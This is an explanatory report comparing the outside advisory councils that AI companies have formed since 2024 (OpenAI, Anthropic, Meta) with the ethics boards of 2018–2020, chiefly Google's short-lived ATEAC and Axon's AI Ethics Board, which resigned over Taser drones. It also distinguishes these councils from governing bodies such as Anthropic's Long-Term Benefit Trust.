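# How AI Company Advisory Councils Since 2024 Differ from the AI Ethics Boards of 2018–2020

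## What is an AI company advisory council, and which bodies are compared here?

An AI company advisory council is a group of outsiders whom a company invites to give advice that it is free to reject. This report compares the groups that technology companies set up between 2018 and 2020 with those set up from 2024 onwards.

On 26 March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), which had eight members. Google wanted the council to consider the hardest questions that came up under the AI principles it had published the year before, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019), Google's president of global affairs, promised four meetings that year and a report on the discussions. The members included a philosopher of digital ethics, an applied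 mathematician, a former US deputy secretary of state and the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. Google closed the council nine days later.

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, also with eight members. The company asked them to advise it, pose questions and help define healthy interaction with AI at every age (*Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, 2025). By June 2026 the page listed six people, all with careers in mental health, child development or public health, or in research on how technology affects these areas. OpenAI planned recurring meetings but no report, though it made a general promise to share what came of the work.

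An advisory council advises a company but cannot bind it, and this was true of both Google's council and OpenAI's. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." The company picks the members, chooses the subjects on which it wants advice, and can dissolve the council when it likes, as Google did.

A company can accept a duty to consult its council before taking certain decisions. It can also accept a duty to respond to the council's advice, with reasons for any advice it rejects. Together, these duties would make a council harder to ignore, but the company would still decide. Google's and OpenAI's announcements included neither duty.

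### Bodies that hold power

Advisory councils are easy to confuse with bodies that do have power over the same companies, partly because the companies recruit similar people for both.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is a governing body because its trustees elect and remove members of Anthropic's board, using a special class of stock, Class T, that the trust owns. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original scheme, which gave the trust one of five directors at first and eventually three. By November 2026 the figure was four of seven, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

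The trust has five seats, four of them filled in October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, names the chair as Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and Stubbs. The fifth seat fell vacant in August, when the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Trustees hold no equity in the company, as Anthropic (2026) noted when Bernanke joined. Anthropic says they also choose their own successors, in consultation with the company.

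The extent of the trust's power is less clear. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and use them to choose the other three directors. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, reports that the company's stock market filing of 26 October explicitly states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Four days before that filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could block important decisions under rules that Anthropic had not disclosed. The accounts are compatible if any blocking happens through the directors whom the trust elects. A reading of the company's charter from before the flotation, loops (2026), *Anthropic's corporate structure*, gives this some support. It found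 that Anthropic must notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

Anthropic also limited the trust's power over one of the four directors the trust chooses, who has "designated" status, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. When the trust nominates that director, or removes the director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee, according to the Reuters story in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. In late October 2026, one of the trust's four board seats was also empty, so the trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors, short of the majority that the design allows.

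The trustees also advise Anthropic's leadership on major decisions, as a council does, but unlike a council, they can replace directors who ignore them.

Meta's Oversight Board decides whether particular posts should stay up, in disputes referred by users and the company. Meta, then called Facebook, published the board's charter in 2019 and named the first 20 members in 2020, among them law professors, a former newspaper editor and a former prime minister of Denmark. The charter requires the company to carry out the board's rulings unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's general policies, but this role is advisory. Meta may reject the recommendations, though it has committed to answering them publicly.

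OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is made up of directors. When the board formed it in May 2024, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and its job was to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman left the committee later that year. By February 2025, OpenAI was saying that the committee could delay a major release until the company had resolved the safety concerns (OpenAI, 2025).

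That authority gained outside backing in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware included the committee in their terms for allowing OpenAI to restructure. Under the California agreement, Stokel-Walker writes, the committee can require changes to safety procedures and stop a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Ordinarily, the chief executive or his delegate still decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

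OpenAI's safety committee had four members in November 2025, with the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter as chair (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, added Paul Christiano, who researches how to keep AI systems to human intentions. Both men sit on the foundation's board and attend the company's board only as observers. This follows from a condition, described in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), that within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, had to be people who were not on the company's board. The public does not know whether the committee has ever used its power. Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether it had halted or altered a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

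### Which bodies the comparison covers

The comparison covers bodies that an AI company publicly announced and either convened itself or had someone else convene. Their members must come from outside the company, and they must have no power to bind it. The requirement of outside members excludes groups of employees, such as OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, which assesses the risks of the company's models. The requirement that the company convene the body excludes groups that outsiders form on their own. One such group, formed by some mathematicians whom OpenAI had approached, is therefore a useful contrast.

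The older bodies are ATEAC and the AI Ethics Board of Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras for police forces. Both are ethics boards in the sense used here, meaning that a company asked them to judge its AI work in general against ethical principles. Axon is not a frontier lab (a company that builds the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta). It is included because its board left the fullest record of the period, whereas ATEAC left little more than a list of members and a cancellation. Axon's board published reports, the company answered them publicly, and the arrangement lasted from 2018 until most of the members resigned in 2022.

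The newer bodies compared here are OpenAI's council on well-being and its Frontier Risk Council of cyber defence specialists, Anthropic's two councils, one on economics and one on national security, and the group of technology executives that Meta named in May 2024.

Because the comparison includes only publicly announced bodies, it leans towards those that companies wanted people to know about. Companies may also take plenty of useful advice from people they never announce. OpenAI had informally consulted many of the experts on its well-being council before forming it, for instance while developing parental controls. If it had never announced the council, there would be little public record of that advice. This bias somewhat weakens any finding that councils serve a public purpose.

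### Five claims to test

Five differences seem to separate the two generations. Each is a claim that the record may or may not bear out.

1. The newer councils consist of domain specialists and former officials, where the older boards consisted of ethicists. A domain specialist is a member chosen for expert knowledge of one field, such as psychiatry or labour economics, and a former official is one chosen for past service in a legislature, government department or intelligence agency. Google's list already strains this claim, since it included a behavioural economist and a diplomat with 33 years' service.
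2. Each newer council has one subject, where the older boards had a general remit. Here the difficulty is deciding what counts as one subject. "Well-being" covers teenagers, people in distress and the everyday habits of anyone who uses ChatGPT, while Axon's board, for all its ethical remit, dealt only with technology for the police.
3. The newer councils rarely publish. What matters is whether the members put out their own words, because a company's summary of what its advisers told it is a different kind of evidence.
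4. Companies convene the newer councils under litigation or regulatory pressure. OpenAI announced its well-being council in the same year that the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued the company. The timing fits, but a lawsuit that precedes a council need not have caused it.
5. The newer councils manage stakeholders more than they influence decisions. Influence here means a company decision that would have been different without the body's advice. Stakeholder management means using the body to reassure regulators, courts, customers, staff or the public, or to gain access to them, whatever its advice.

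The claims about members and subjects are the same observation. A company that wants advice on mental health will invite people who study it, so learning that a single-subject council has specialists adds little once we know its subject.

The claim about purpose is the hardest to settle because it depends on what a company would have done without its council, which usually only the company knows. A council can also serve both purposes at once. Critics of the older boards accused companies of ethics washing, which means publicizing ethical activity instead of changing their conduct or accepting regulation. So evidence that the newer councils reassure people would not be enough to distinguish them from the older boards.

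Two older boards and five newer councils are too few for statistics. Even if all five newer councils had a single subject and neither older board did, picking two of the seven bodies at random as the older ones would produce that split one time in 21. With one exception among the newer councils, the chance rises to one in seven, which is very weak evidence. Both figures overstate the evidence because they treat the seven bodies as independent. OpenAI and Anthropic together convened four of the five newer councils, and each company can see what the other does.

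One clear exception is enough to refute a claim that every older board was of a certain kind, and a well-documented case can show, step by step, how advice reached a decision or failed to. But the bodies have to be comparable on the point in question, and their different ages make that harder. ATEAC published nothing, but it lasted only nine days. Axon's board has a complete history of about four years, while OpenAI's well-being council is little more than a year old and could still publish a great deal.

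## What did the AI ethics boards of 2018–2020 do, and how did they end?

Google and Axon both gave their boards broad remits, and both faced public protests over who sat on them. Google closed its board, ATEAC, before it met. Axon kept its board, and for about three years its advice shaped products Axon sold to police forces. In June 2022, Axon bypassed the board and announced drones carrying Tasers.

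### Google's council, 26 March to 4 April 2019

Google had been working for the Pentagon on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse images and could have made drone strikes more accurate. After employees protested, Google said it would not renew the contract, and in June 2018 it published its AI principles. *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council* (Kowitt, 2019) traces ATEAC partly to that backlash. Google wanted the council to help put the principles into practice, according to *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* (Bergen, 2019). The company therefore had reason to care what its employees thought of the members.

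Google did not say what the members would do at their first meeting, planned for April. Joanna Bryson, a member and an AI researcher at the University of Bath, writes in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (Bryson, 2019) that they were to spend a whole day "stress testing" a face recognition policy Google had drafted. That was at least a quarter of the time Google expected from each member. Bryson adds that Google never meant the council to have executive control. She also rejected the label "ethics board" because Google wanted people with many kinds of knowledge, not all of whom needed to know ethics. ATEAC's remit still fits the term as this report uses it.

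Within the week, Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, announced that he was declining the invitation to join the council because he did not believe it was the right forum. He would not elaborate. Kowitt's account dates the announcement to 31 March, while The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019) dates it to 30 March.

In an open letter on 1 April, Google employees then demanded the removal of Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, for views they described as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant". They cited tweets in which James opposed the Equality Act, a US bill to prohibit discrimination on the basis of sex, sexual orientation or gender identity. Business Insider reported more than 500 employee signatures early on, and the organisers eventually counted over 2,300, along with some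 300 supporters from outside the company.

In a passage of the letter quoted by Boing Boing (2019), the employees wrote that the person who took credit for appointing James had defended the choice as a way to get "diversity of thought". They replied that a seat on the council endorsed James's views and implied that those views deserved a place in Google's decisions. This objection applied whether or not the council had any power, because it concerned the honour of the seat itself.

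Bryson saw a seat on the board differently. Google had told her that it wanted a varied group of people who knew things the company did not, and who would say exactly what they thought but could also listen and change their minds. If the job was to find faults in a policy Google's staff had written, a member many of them disliked might be useful. But Google had not published its criteria, so its employees had only a list of names to judge by.

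Common Dreams (2019) reported that campaigners objected to a second member, Dyan Gibbens. Gibbens was an expert in unmanned systems and ran Trumbull, a company with business in defence. Her appointment was awkward because the council was created partly in response to a protest about drone strikes.

The remaining members were divided about what to do. The Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi said Google had not told him beforehand who the other members would be. He supported the campaign against James but stayed on, arguing that he should at least try to make a difference before resigning. Bryson recalled putting off reading an email that "finally" named the other members. She too wanted to stay and told The Register that she would have tried to persuade James in meetings.

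On 4 April Google told the news site Vox that it was ending the council (Piper, 2019, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*). The company said ATEAC could not work as intended "in the current environment" and that it would find other ways to get outside opinions. It had neither removed James nor defended the appointment. The petition's organisers celebrated. Bryson had expected Google either to stand by its decision or to correct it, and wrote that those who had called her naive were right. No outsider on the council had tested Google's face recognition policy, which was still in place.

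James replied in *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible* (James, 2019), which appeared in the Washington Post and, on 11 April, on the Heritage Foundation's site. James accused Google of giving in to "a rage mob". The foundation relied on Google search and YouTube to reach its audience, James explained, and was worried by reports that Google suppressed conservative voices. The invitation had been a reassuring sign that the company wanted to treat a wide range of views fairly. James asked how Google could now expect conservatives to defend it against hostile policies from the left. This is one angry member's interpretation and does not show why Google issued the invitation, but it does show that the seat had begun to work as stakeholder management on at least one person before the council had given any advice.

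### What critics said had gone wrong

Critics faulted how Google chose the members, what it asked of them and how little power it gave them. Many of their arguments appear in *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, for which MIT Technology Review asked a dozen experts what the company should do next.

The experts agreed that Google should have explained how it chose ATEAC's members but disagreed about whom it should have chosen. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, wanted companies to publish their selection criteria. The philosopher Patrick Lin wanted more trained ethicists. He counted one philosopher on ATEAC and compared this to a council on AI law with only one lawyer. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, wanted Google to hear from people whom AI systems might harm and to pay them for reviewing its products. Sam Gregory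 of the human rights organisation Witness would have ruled out anyone with a record of discrimination. A council that met all these demands would have been quite different from the deliberately mixed group that Bryson defended.

Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University doubted that four meetings a year could change research or products in such a fast-moving field. Jake Metcalf, of the research institute Data & Society, thought the more basic problem was confusion over the word "ethics". Companies use it for the daily work of finding and reducing harms, such as running a tool that detects bias, but it also covers judgements about whether a product should exist at all. He thought companies liked the first kind of ethics and were terrified of the second. Google's plan to have members test a draft policy could have led to either kind, depending on whether they were free to conclude that the company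 should not sell face recognition.

Several of the experts thought advice alone was too weak. Gregory wanted the group to have authority to refuse projects, and the philosopher Evan Selinger wanted it to have "clear and robust institutional powers". Piper made a milder proposal, quoted in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019), that the board publish specific recommendations and Google tell the public whether it had followed them and why.

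ATEAC ended because of a dispute about its membership, which supports the complaint about selection. It closed too soon to show whether four meetings would have been too few, or whether Google would have ignored its advice. Google's employees changed a company decision that week, which is why two of the experts, Os Keyes and Anna Lauren Hoffmann, put more faith in organised staff than in another council.

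### How Axon's board worked

Axon's board first met on 26 April 2018 in Scottsdale, Arizona. The eight founding members included a police chief, a sheriff, the president of the Police Foundation, a computer scientist and a law professor, according to Police Magazine's *Axon Launches Artificial Intelligence Ethics Board for Public Safety* (2018). Axon promised two meetings a year and one or two public reports.

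Axon's new board also met protests on its first day. Segarra (2018), in *Police Body Cameras Could Get Facial Recognition Technology*, reported that more than 40 groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the civil rights organisation NAACP, had written to the board while Axon was considering face recognition for its cameras. They asked the board to declare live face recognition on body cameras unethical under any conditions and to review all of Axon's digital products. They also said an ethics process would have no legitimacy unless it gave a central place to people from the most heavily policed communities.

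Axon had invited members of the civil liberties and racial justice community to join the board, but most had declined, some because of the protest and some because they did not want to sign non-disclosure agreements. Axon kept the board, whereas Google would dissolve its own a year later. It added members whom the first ones had suggested, reaching eleven by June 2019. The members printed the critics' letter in full at the back of their first report and admitted that the board was still less diverse than it should be. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had signed the letter, and by 2022 its surveillance litigation director, Jennifer Lynch, was on the board.

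The Axon AI Ethics Board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes how the board worked. In theory members could comment on everything Axon made, but they soon found that they had neither the time nor the expertise, so they concentrated on AI products that the company was considering or developing. Each member could receive $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of the two full meetings, although some took nothing or gave the money away. Meetings usually lasted two days, and Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, regularly attended. At Axon's request the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, provided the board's staff, and Axon paid it $20,000 towards the cost. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, was also a board member.

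At its first meeting, the board established operating principles, which it framed as commitments by Axon. The first required Axon to make sure the board could discuss the pros and cons of any new AI application or police technology it was considering that had substantial ethical risks. Axon would also discuss products that raised ethical concerns with the board before launching them. Under the other principles, Axon would tell members how its algorithms worked, what data it had trained them on and how it protected that data.

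The non-disclosure agreements let board members speak freely about a technology only after Axon had made it public, so they could not discuss products the company dropped before then. This makes their influence hard to measure, since a product they talked Axon out of early would leave no public trace. Members thought early advice was the most effective, because a company can still change a design cheaply at that stage, so outsiders may know least about the board's best work.

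At first, Axon took its commitment to disclose so seriously that its presentations took up much of the meetings. Members also once learned of a product only shortly before they had to discuss it. After they complained, Axon sent briefings and short videos in advance and timed meetings to fit product development. The members wrote in the first report that Axon had never refused them information they had asked for.

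They also wrote a four-step framework for judging products. The first step was to describe a particular use of the technology, and the second was to ask what problem it would solve and how certain that was. The third was to look for harms, including misuse, loss of privacy, racial disparities and uses that might be added later. The fourth was to consider how design could increase the benefits and reduce the harms. Some proposals failed at the second step because the members found no meaningful benefit.

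### Face recognition, number plates and social media

In its first year, the board spent more time on face recognition than on anything else. Axon distinguished face matching, which compares a face with a database to identify the person, from face detection, which only finds that a face is present. It was developing detection and re-identification, which follows the same face through a video, to blur faces in footage before its release. The board strongly supported this because costly editing can keep body camera footage from the public, but it had doubts about matching.

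The members examined three uses that they expected to be among the less controversial. Police might identify a driver who had forgotten her licence, find missing people whose families had registered them, or spot people on a short list of wanted suspects. Each use raised more problems than the members had expected. For the forgotten licence, nobody knew how often the problem arose, and a driver's consent would mean little because people often feel unable to refuse a police officer. Most open warrants in the United States are for minor offences, so a system for finding dangerous suspects could easily expand into one that mainly caught people with unpaid fines.

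In June 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. It performed poorly in real conditions, and it was less accurate for people of colour than for white people and for women than for men. The members distrusted general accuracy claims, such as 99%, because accuracy varies with conditions such as lighting, distance and movement. They preferred to count false matches and missed matches separately. Some false matches are acceptable in a search for a missing person, but a false match with a wanted suspect can lead police to confront an innocent person.

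The board asked Axon to commit to not developing face matching products and to reply publicly to the report. It did not ask for the permanent ban that the civil rights groups had wanted, and left open whether the technology could ever be justified on body cameras. Axon answered on 27 June, according to *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019). Smith said that, consistent with the board's recommendation, Axon would not commercialize face matching on its body cameras "at this time", as quoted by Complex. Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board* states that Axon agreed to this "and other recommendations".

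This is the best-known example of the board's influence, though the evidence is weaker than for some lesser-known ones. Axon had told the members that none of its staff were working on putting face matching into a product, and Smith also mentioned the technical limits of using it on body cameras. The company might well have waited without a board, at least for a while. But it probably would not have made a public commitment on its own, with published reasons, that critics could later hold it to.

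The board's second report, in October 2019, dealt with automated licence plate readers, cameras that read and record number plates. Axon had already announced that it would enter this market. The report made 15 recommendations and called for regulation of the whole industry. The board updated its advice when Axon developed Fleet 3, a video system for police cars and the company's first product with a plate reader. Axon kept the product and, according to Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*, accepted nearly all of the advice.

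Axon reversed course more clearly in 2020, over a feature that let members of the public capture web pages and social media posts and send them to the police as evidence. Board members worried about privacy, deepfakes and the safety of people reporting police misconduct. Axon then disconnected the feature from Axon Citizen, its service for collecting evidence from the public. This is stronger evidence of the board's influence than the decision on face matching, because Axon had built the feature and withdrew it after the members objected. The account comes from the Policing Project, which staffed the board and had an interest in its success. But the members who resigned in 2022 repeated it in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), when they no longer had reason to flatter Axon.

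Some of the board's advice affected Axon itself. Members kept telling the company that its real customers were the communities that police forces serve. Axon hired Regina Holloway, formerly of the Policing Project, as its first vice president of community impact, and formed a coalition of community leaders to comment on its products. After a discussion of algorithmic bias, it also began training employees to recognise their own unconscious biases.

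### The vote on Taser drones

In 2021 Axon told its AI ethics board about Project ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot and fire from a distance. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed et al., 2023) gives the fullest account of what followed. Nine former board members wrote it with two Policing Project staff, so it gives the view of those who left.

The members spent more than a year on the proposal. Several refused to consider some uses at all, such as controlling crowds at protests or patrolling the border. The board settled on the use that seemed most persuasive, which was confronting an armed person. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so an officer in that situation often cannot use one safely and may fire a gun instead. A drone could bring the Taser closer and perhaps save the person's life.

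They then designed the pilot programme they would find easiest to defend. A human would have to decide each time whether to fire, and the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor had confirmed that firing was lawful. Police forces would publish video of each incident. All but one member wanted local legislators to authorise the drones before any police force used them. Axon would have to be able to disable the weapon if a customer misused it.

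Whether Taser drones would save lives depended on whether police would use them instead of guns or in addition to them. Axon paid for a review of research on ordinary Tasers, which found only three studies that could show cause and effect, and their results conflicted. In Chicago, officers who received Tasers used force 10% more often overall and did not use their guns less, although incidents fell after Axon changed its training in 2012. In a British study, the presence of officers with Tasers raised the use of force by 23%, but the researchers had not assigned the Tasers at random. In a Las Vegas training exercise, officers used Tasers in place of more severe force, but they were in no danger.

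In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against Axon going ahead, even with the pilot the members had designed. The four in favour thought the safeguards were good enough for a trial in a few cities, given that American police had shot and killed more than 1,000 people in the past year. The eight against mainly doubted that police forces would follow the safeguards. The United States has some 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality, and officers seldom face personal consequences for misconduct. A force that Axon had vetted could still hire someone whom another force had dismissed. One study found that in Florida alone, an average of just under 1,100 previously fired officers were working each year.

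Axon had agreed to a public report on the decision, and the members had begun writing it. In late May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, less than three weeks after the vote, Smith announced that Axon was "officially beginning development" of a remotely operated, non-lethal drone to stop school shootings. Under the plan described in *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (Barrett, 2022), Axon would fit the drones into school ceilings, in cases resembling smoke detectors, and a trained pilot would fly one at the attacker after a teacher pressed a panic button.

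The board had never evaluated this use. Smith had described it in a 2019 book, and the members had discussed it briefly, but they had proposed no safeguards for schools. Many members thought it impractical, because mass shooters often wear body armour and a drone cannot get through a closed door. They also objected to the cameras that would guide the drones. The board had warned Axon for years against constant live surveillance, which the company was now proposing for schools.

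Axon told the members about the announcement shortly before making it, and they objected strongly. Friedman told The Markup, in *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, that he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board, which the operating principles required. Smith told the Associated Press that he wanted to start a public conversation, partly because the police in Uvalde had waited more than an hour before confronting the gunman.

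Whether Axon broke its word depends on which part of the principle applies. Axon had promised discussion before launching a product, and it had nothing to launch, since it expected even a proof of concept to take until the following year. But it had also promised the board a chance to discuss any new application it was considering. A drone in a school ceiling was a new application by any ordinary reading, and a warning shortly before the announcement gave the members no real chance to assess it. The members could also reasonably believe that development had "officially" begun, since a company that only wants a conversation does not usually announce that.

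### The resignations and what followed

Nine members of Axon's ethics board resigned on 6 June 2022. They wrote that they had always known they were only advisers and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but that this was "more than any of us can abide". The Policing Project stopped staffing the board at the same time, and the board disbanded soon afterwards.

Accounts of the board's size differ. *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), a Policing Project press release issued that day, gives 13 members. The former members' own report gives 12, which matches the number of votes. If the board had 12 members, at least one of the nine who resigned over how the company had behaved had voted for the Taser drone pilot, since only eight had voted against it.

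Axon paused the project as the resignations became public. *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (Balsamo, 2022) reported Smith saying that the discussion had given the company a "deeper appreciation" of the issues. Smith also thought it unfortunate that members had withdrawn before Axon could hear and address their technical questions. Friedman asked why the company could not have waited, when its own best estimate was that it would have nothing to offer for a couple of years.

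The formal vote did not keep Axon from announcing the drones, but the public resignations, together with wider criticism, got the company to pause the project. Members can resign only once, though, and doing so ends their access to products in development, which they had called one of the main benefits of serving on the board.

In September 2022 Axon formed a replacement, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, made up of academics and community leaders. Axon said the council was independent and would advise on "a limited number of products per year". In 2023 The Markup found that an Axon executive vice president led the council, and that Axon's website had no reports from it and no copy of its operating principles. Axon would not make council members available for interviews. The council was less open than the board it replaced, and it was formed between the two periods this report compares.

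The old board's reports had meanwhile disappeared from Axon's website, and the page that had carried them led to Smith's letter announcing the pause. The reports survive because the Policing Project had also published them. Its *Reports of the Axon Ai Ethics Board* summarizes all three. If Axon had been the only publisher, the public might have had to rely on the company's account of what its advisers had said.

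Axon did not abandon the drones. In April 2023 it said that it saw a future for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, though the idea was at an early stage. That July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. One Sky-Hero device distracts people with a noise as loud as a semi-automatic rifle. Axon had not shipped a Taser drone to any customer by then. A foundation that held Axon shares asked the other shareholders to vote to end the work. Axon replied with its own estimate that police could have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings, but did not give The Markup the analysis behind that figure.

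The commitment on face matching lasted longer, but it also ended. On 3 December 2025, up to 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. No other police force had tested the system, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). The cameras could recognise about 7,000 people on a "high risk" watch list, according to Ada Derana's *AI-powered police body cameras get tested in Canada* (2025). This resembled the third use the board had considered in 2019, finding people on a wanted list, though the board had imagined a small list.

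Smith said the trial was "early-stage field research", not a product launch. Friedman objected in the Daily Herald that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert scrutiny. Axon had promised in 2019 only that it would not sell the technology "at this time". By 2025, the board that had set conditions for revisiting that decision no longer existed.

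## Who sits on the newer councils, and what are they asked about?

Google and Axon both assembled boards from a mix of professions. Since 2024, AI companies have mostly given each council one subject and chosen its members from one profession or a few related ones.

The table lists the five newer councils and three other bodies for comparison. OpenAI's Nonprofit Commission advised on charitable giving, and Anthropic's higher education advisers deal with one group of customers. The mathematicians' group is independent of any company.

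| Body | Announced | Members at launch | Subject | Main professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Advisory Group | 22 May 2024 | 4 | Technology, products and growth | Technology executives and an investor |
| OpenAI Nonprofit Commission | 15 April 2025 | 4, plus a convener | OpenAI's philanthropy | Leaders in civil rights, public health, media and finance |
| Anthropic Economic Advisory Council | 28 April 2025 | 8 | Effects of AI on jobs and growth | Academic economists |
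| Anthropic higher education advisory board | 21 August 2025 | At least 5 | AI in universities | Former university presidents, campus technology leaders |
| Anthropic National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council | 27 August 2025 | 11 | Work for the US and allied governments | Former senators and senior officials |
| OpenAI Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | 14 October 2025 | 8 | Healthy use of ChatGPT and the video app Sora | Researchers in psychology, mental health and computing |
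| OpenAI Frontier Risk Council | 10 December 2025, as a plan | None named | Cybersecurity first, other risky capabilities later | Cyber defenders |
| Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence | 21 September 2026 | 9 | AI in mathematical research | Mathematicians |

The sizes of some councils are uncertain. Verdict names eight founding members of Anthropic's economics council (the launch date comes from PYMNTS's *Anthropic Forms Council to Explore AI’s Economic Implications*). Hendrick's *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI’s Economic Impact on New Council*, published slightly later, counts ten. Anthropic had said it would add members, which may explain the difference. Government Technology mentions two former university presidents and three campus technology leaders on the higher education board, so it had at least five members. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI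 capabilities advance* (2025), OpenAI promised to say more "soon" about the Frontier Risk Council but named no members.

### Ethicists then, specialists now?

Luciano Floridi, the Oxford philosopher, was the only professional ethicist on Google's council, ATEAC. Google also introduced Joanna Bryson as "a longtime leader in AI ethics", but she taught in a computer science department. The other six came from other fields. Walker described De Kai as working on natural language processing and music technology, and Bubacarr Bah as an applied mathematician. Alessandro Acquisti, who declined the seat, was a behavioural economist who studied privacy. Dyan Gibbens was an industrial engineering expert who ran a company. Kay Coles James and William Burns led think tanks after working in government.

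Axon's board fits the contrast even less well. At least five of its eight founding members came from policing, law or computer science, so ethicists cannot have been a majority.

The other half of the claim is better supported. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI named 31 people when they launched the four main councils whose members are public, and none of the 31 is an ethicist by profession. But this is weak evidence of a change, and its strength depends on whether Bryson counts as an ethicist. If Floridi is the only ethicist among those 31 people and ATEAC's eight, random assignment would put him on ATEAC about one time in five. If Bryson is an ethicist too, it would put both of them there about one time in 26.

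A council without ethicists can still have members who raise ethical questions. Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, a psychology professor on OpenAI's well-being council, had already written that the use of unreliable social AI among children was "of immense ethical concern", which is a judgement about whether some products should reach some customers at all.

The bigger difference is that members of each newer council have more similar backgrounds. Two of the eight members of Google's ATEAC came from computer science, and no other academic field had more than one. Everyone on Anthropic's economics council is an economist, everyone on its national security council has worked in or for government, and all four of Meta's advisers have run technology companies or invested in them. ATEAC had specialists, but few who could check each other's work. A mathematician and a diplomat can explain things to each other,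 but they cannot spot each other's mistakes as easily as two labour economists can.

OpenAI's well-being council falls in between, since its members approach one subject from several fields. *OpenAI unveils "wellness" council; suicide prevention expert not included* (Belanger, 2025) lists all eight. David Bickham studies how social media affects children's mental health, and Mathilde Cerioli studies how AI affects their development. Munmun De Choudhury is a professor of interactive computing, and Andrew Przybylski is a professor of human behaviour and technology. Dennis-Tiwary also co-founded a company that makes digital games for mental health. David Mohr runs a centre on treatment through technology at Northwestern University, and Sara Johansen founded a digital mental health clinic at Stanford. Robert Ross, a former paediatrician, ran a health foundation in California for more than two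 decades.

Ross had already served on OpenAI's Nonprofit Commission. OpenAI (2025) appointed him alongside Dolores Huerta, who co-founded the United Farm Workers union; Monica Lozano, a newspaper publisher and foundation head; and Jack Oliver, a lawyer and investor who had co-chaired the anti-poverty ONE Campaign. OpenAI chose them for their experience with community organisations rather than for knowledge of AI. The commission came closer than any of the main councils to giving a voice to the people a company's decisions affect, as some of ATEAC's critics had wanted. But it was asked how OpenAI should give money away, and it was due to report within 90 days.

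### Former officials

Like the newer councils, ATEAC included former government officials. One of the two, Burns, later directed the CIA from 2021 to 2025. His deputy there, David Cohen, joined Anthropic's national security council a few months after leaving office.

A council made up entirely of such people is new. Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors* describes the careers of all eleven members of Anthropic's council. Jon Tester, a former Democratic senator, chaired a Senate subcommittee that oversaw $800 billion in defence and intelligence spending. Patrick Shanahan was acting secretary of defence in the first Trump administration. Dave Luber led cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, and Christopher Fonzone was the top lawyer in the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies.

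Several of the others form political pairs. Tester's counterpart is Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator. Lisa Gordon-Hagerty ran the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons under Trump, and Jill Hruby ran it under Biden. Josh Hodges was national security adviser to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and Mike Kuiken did the same job for Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate.

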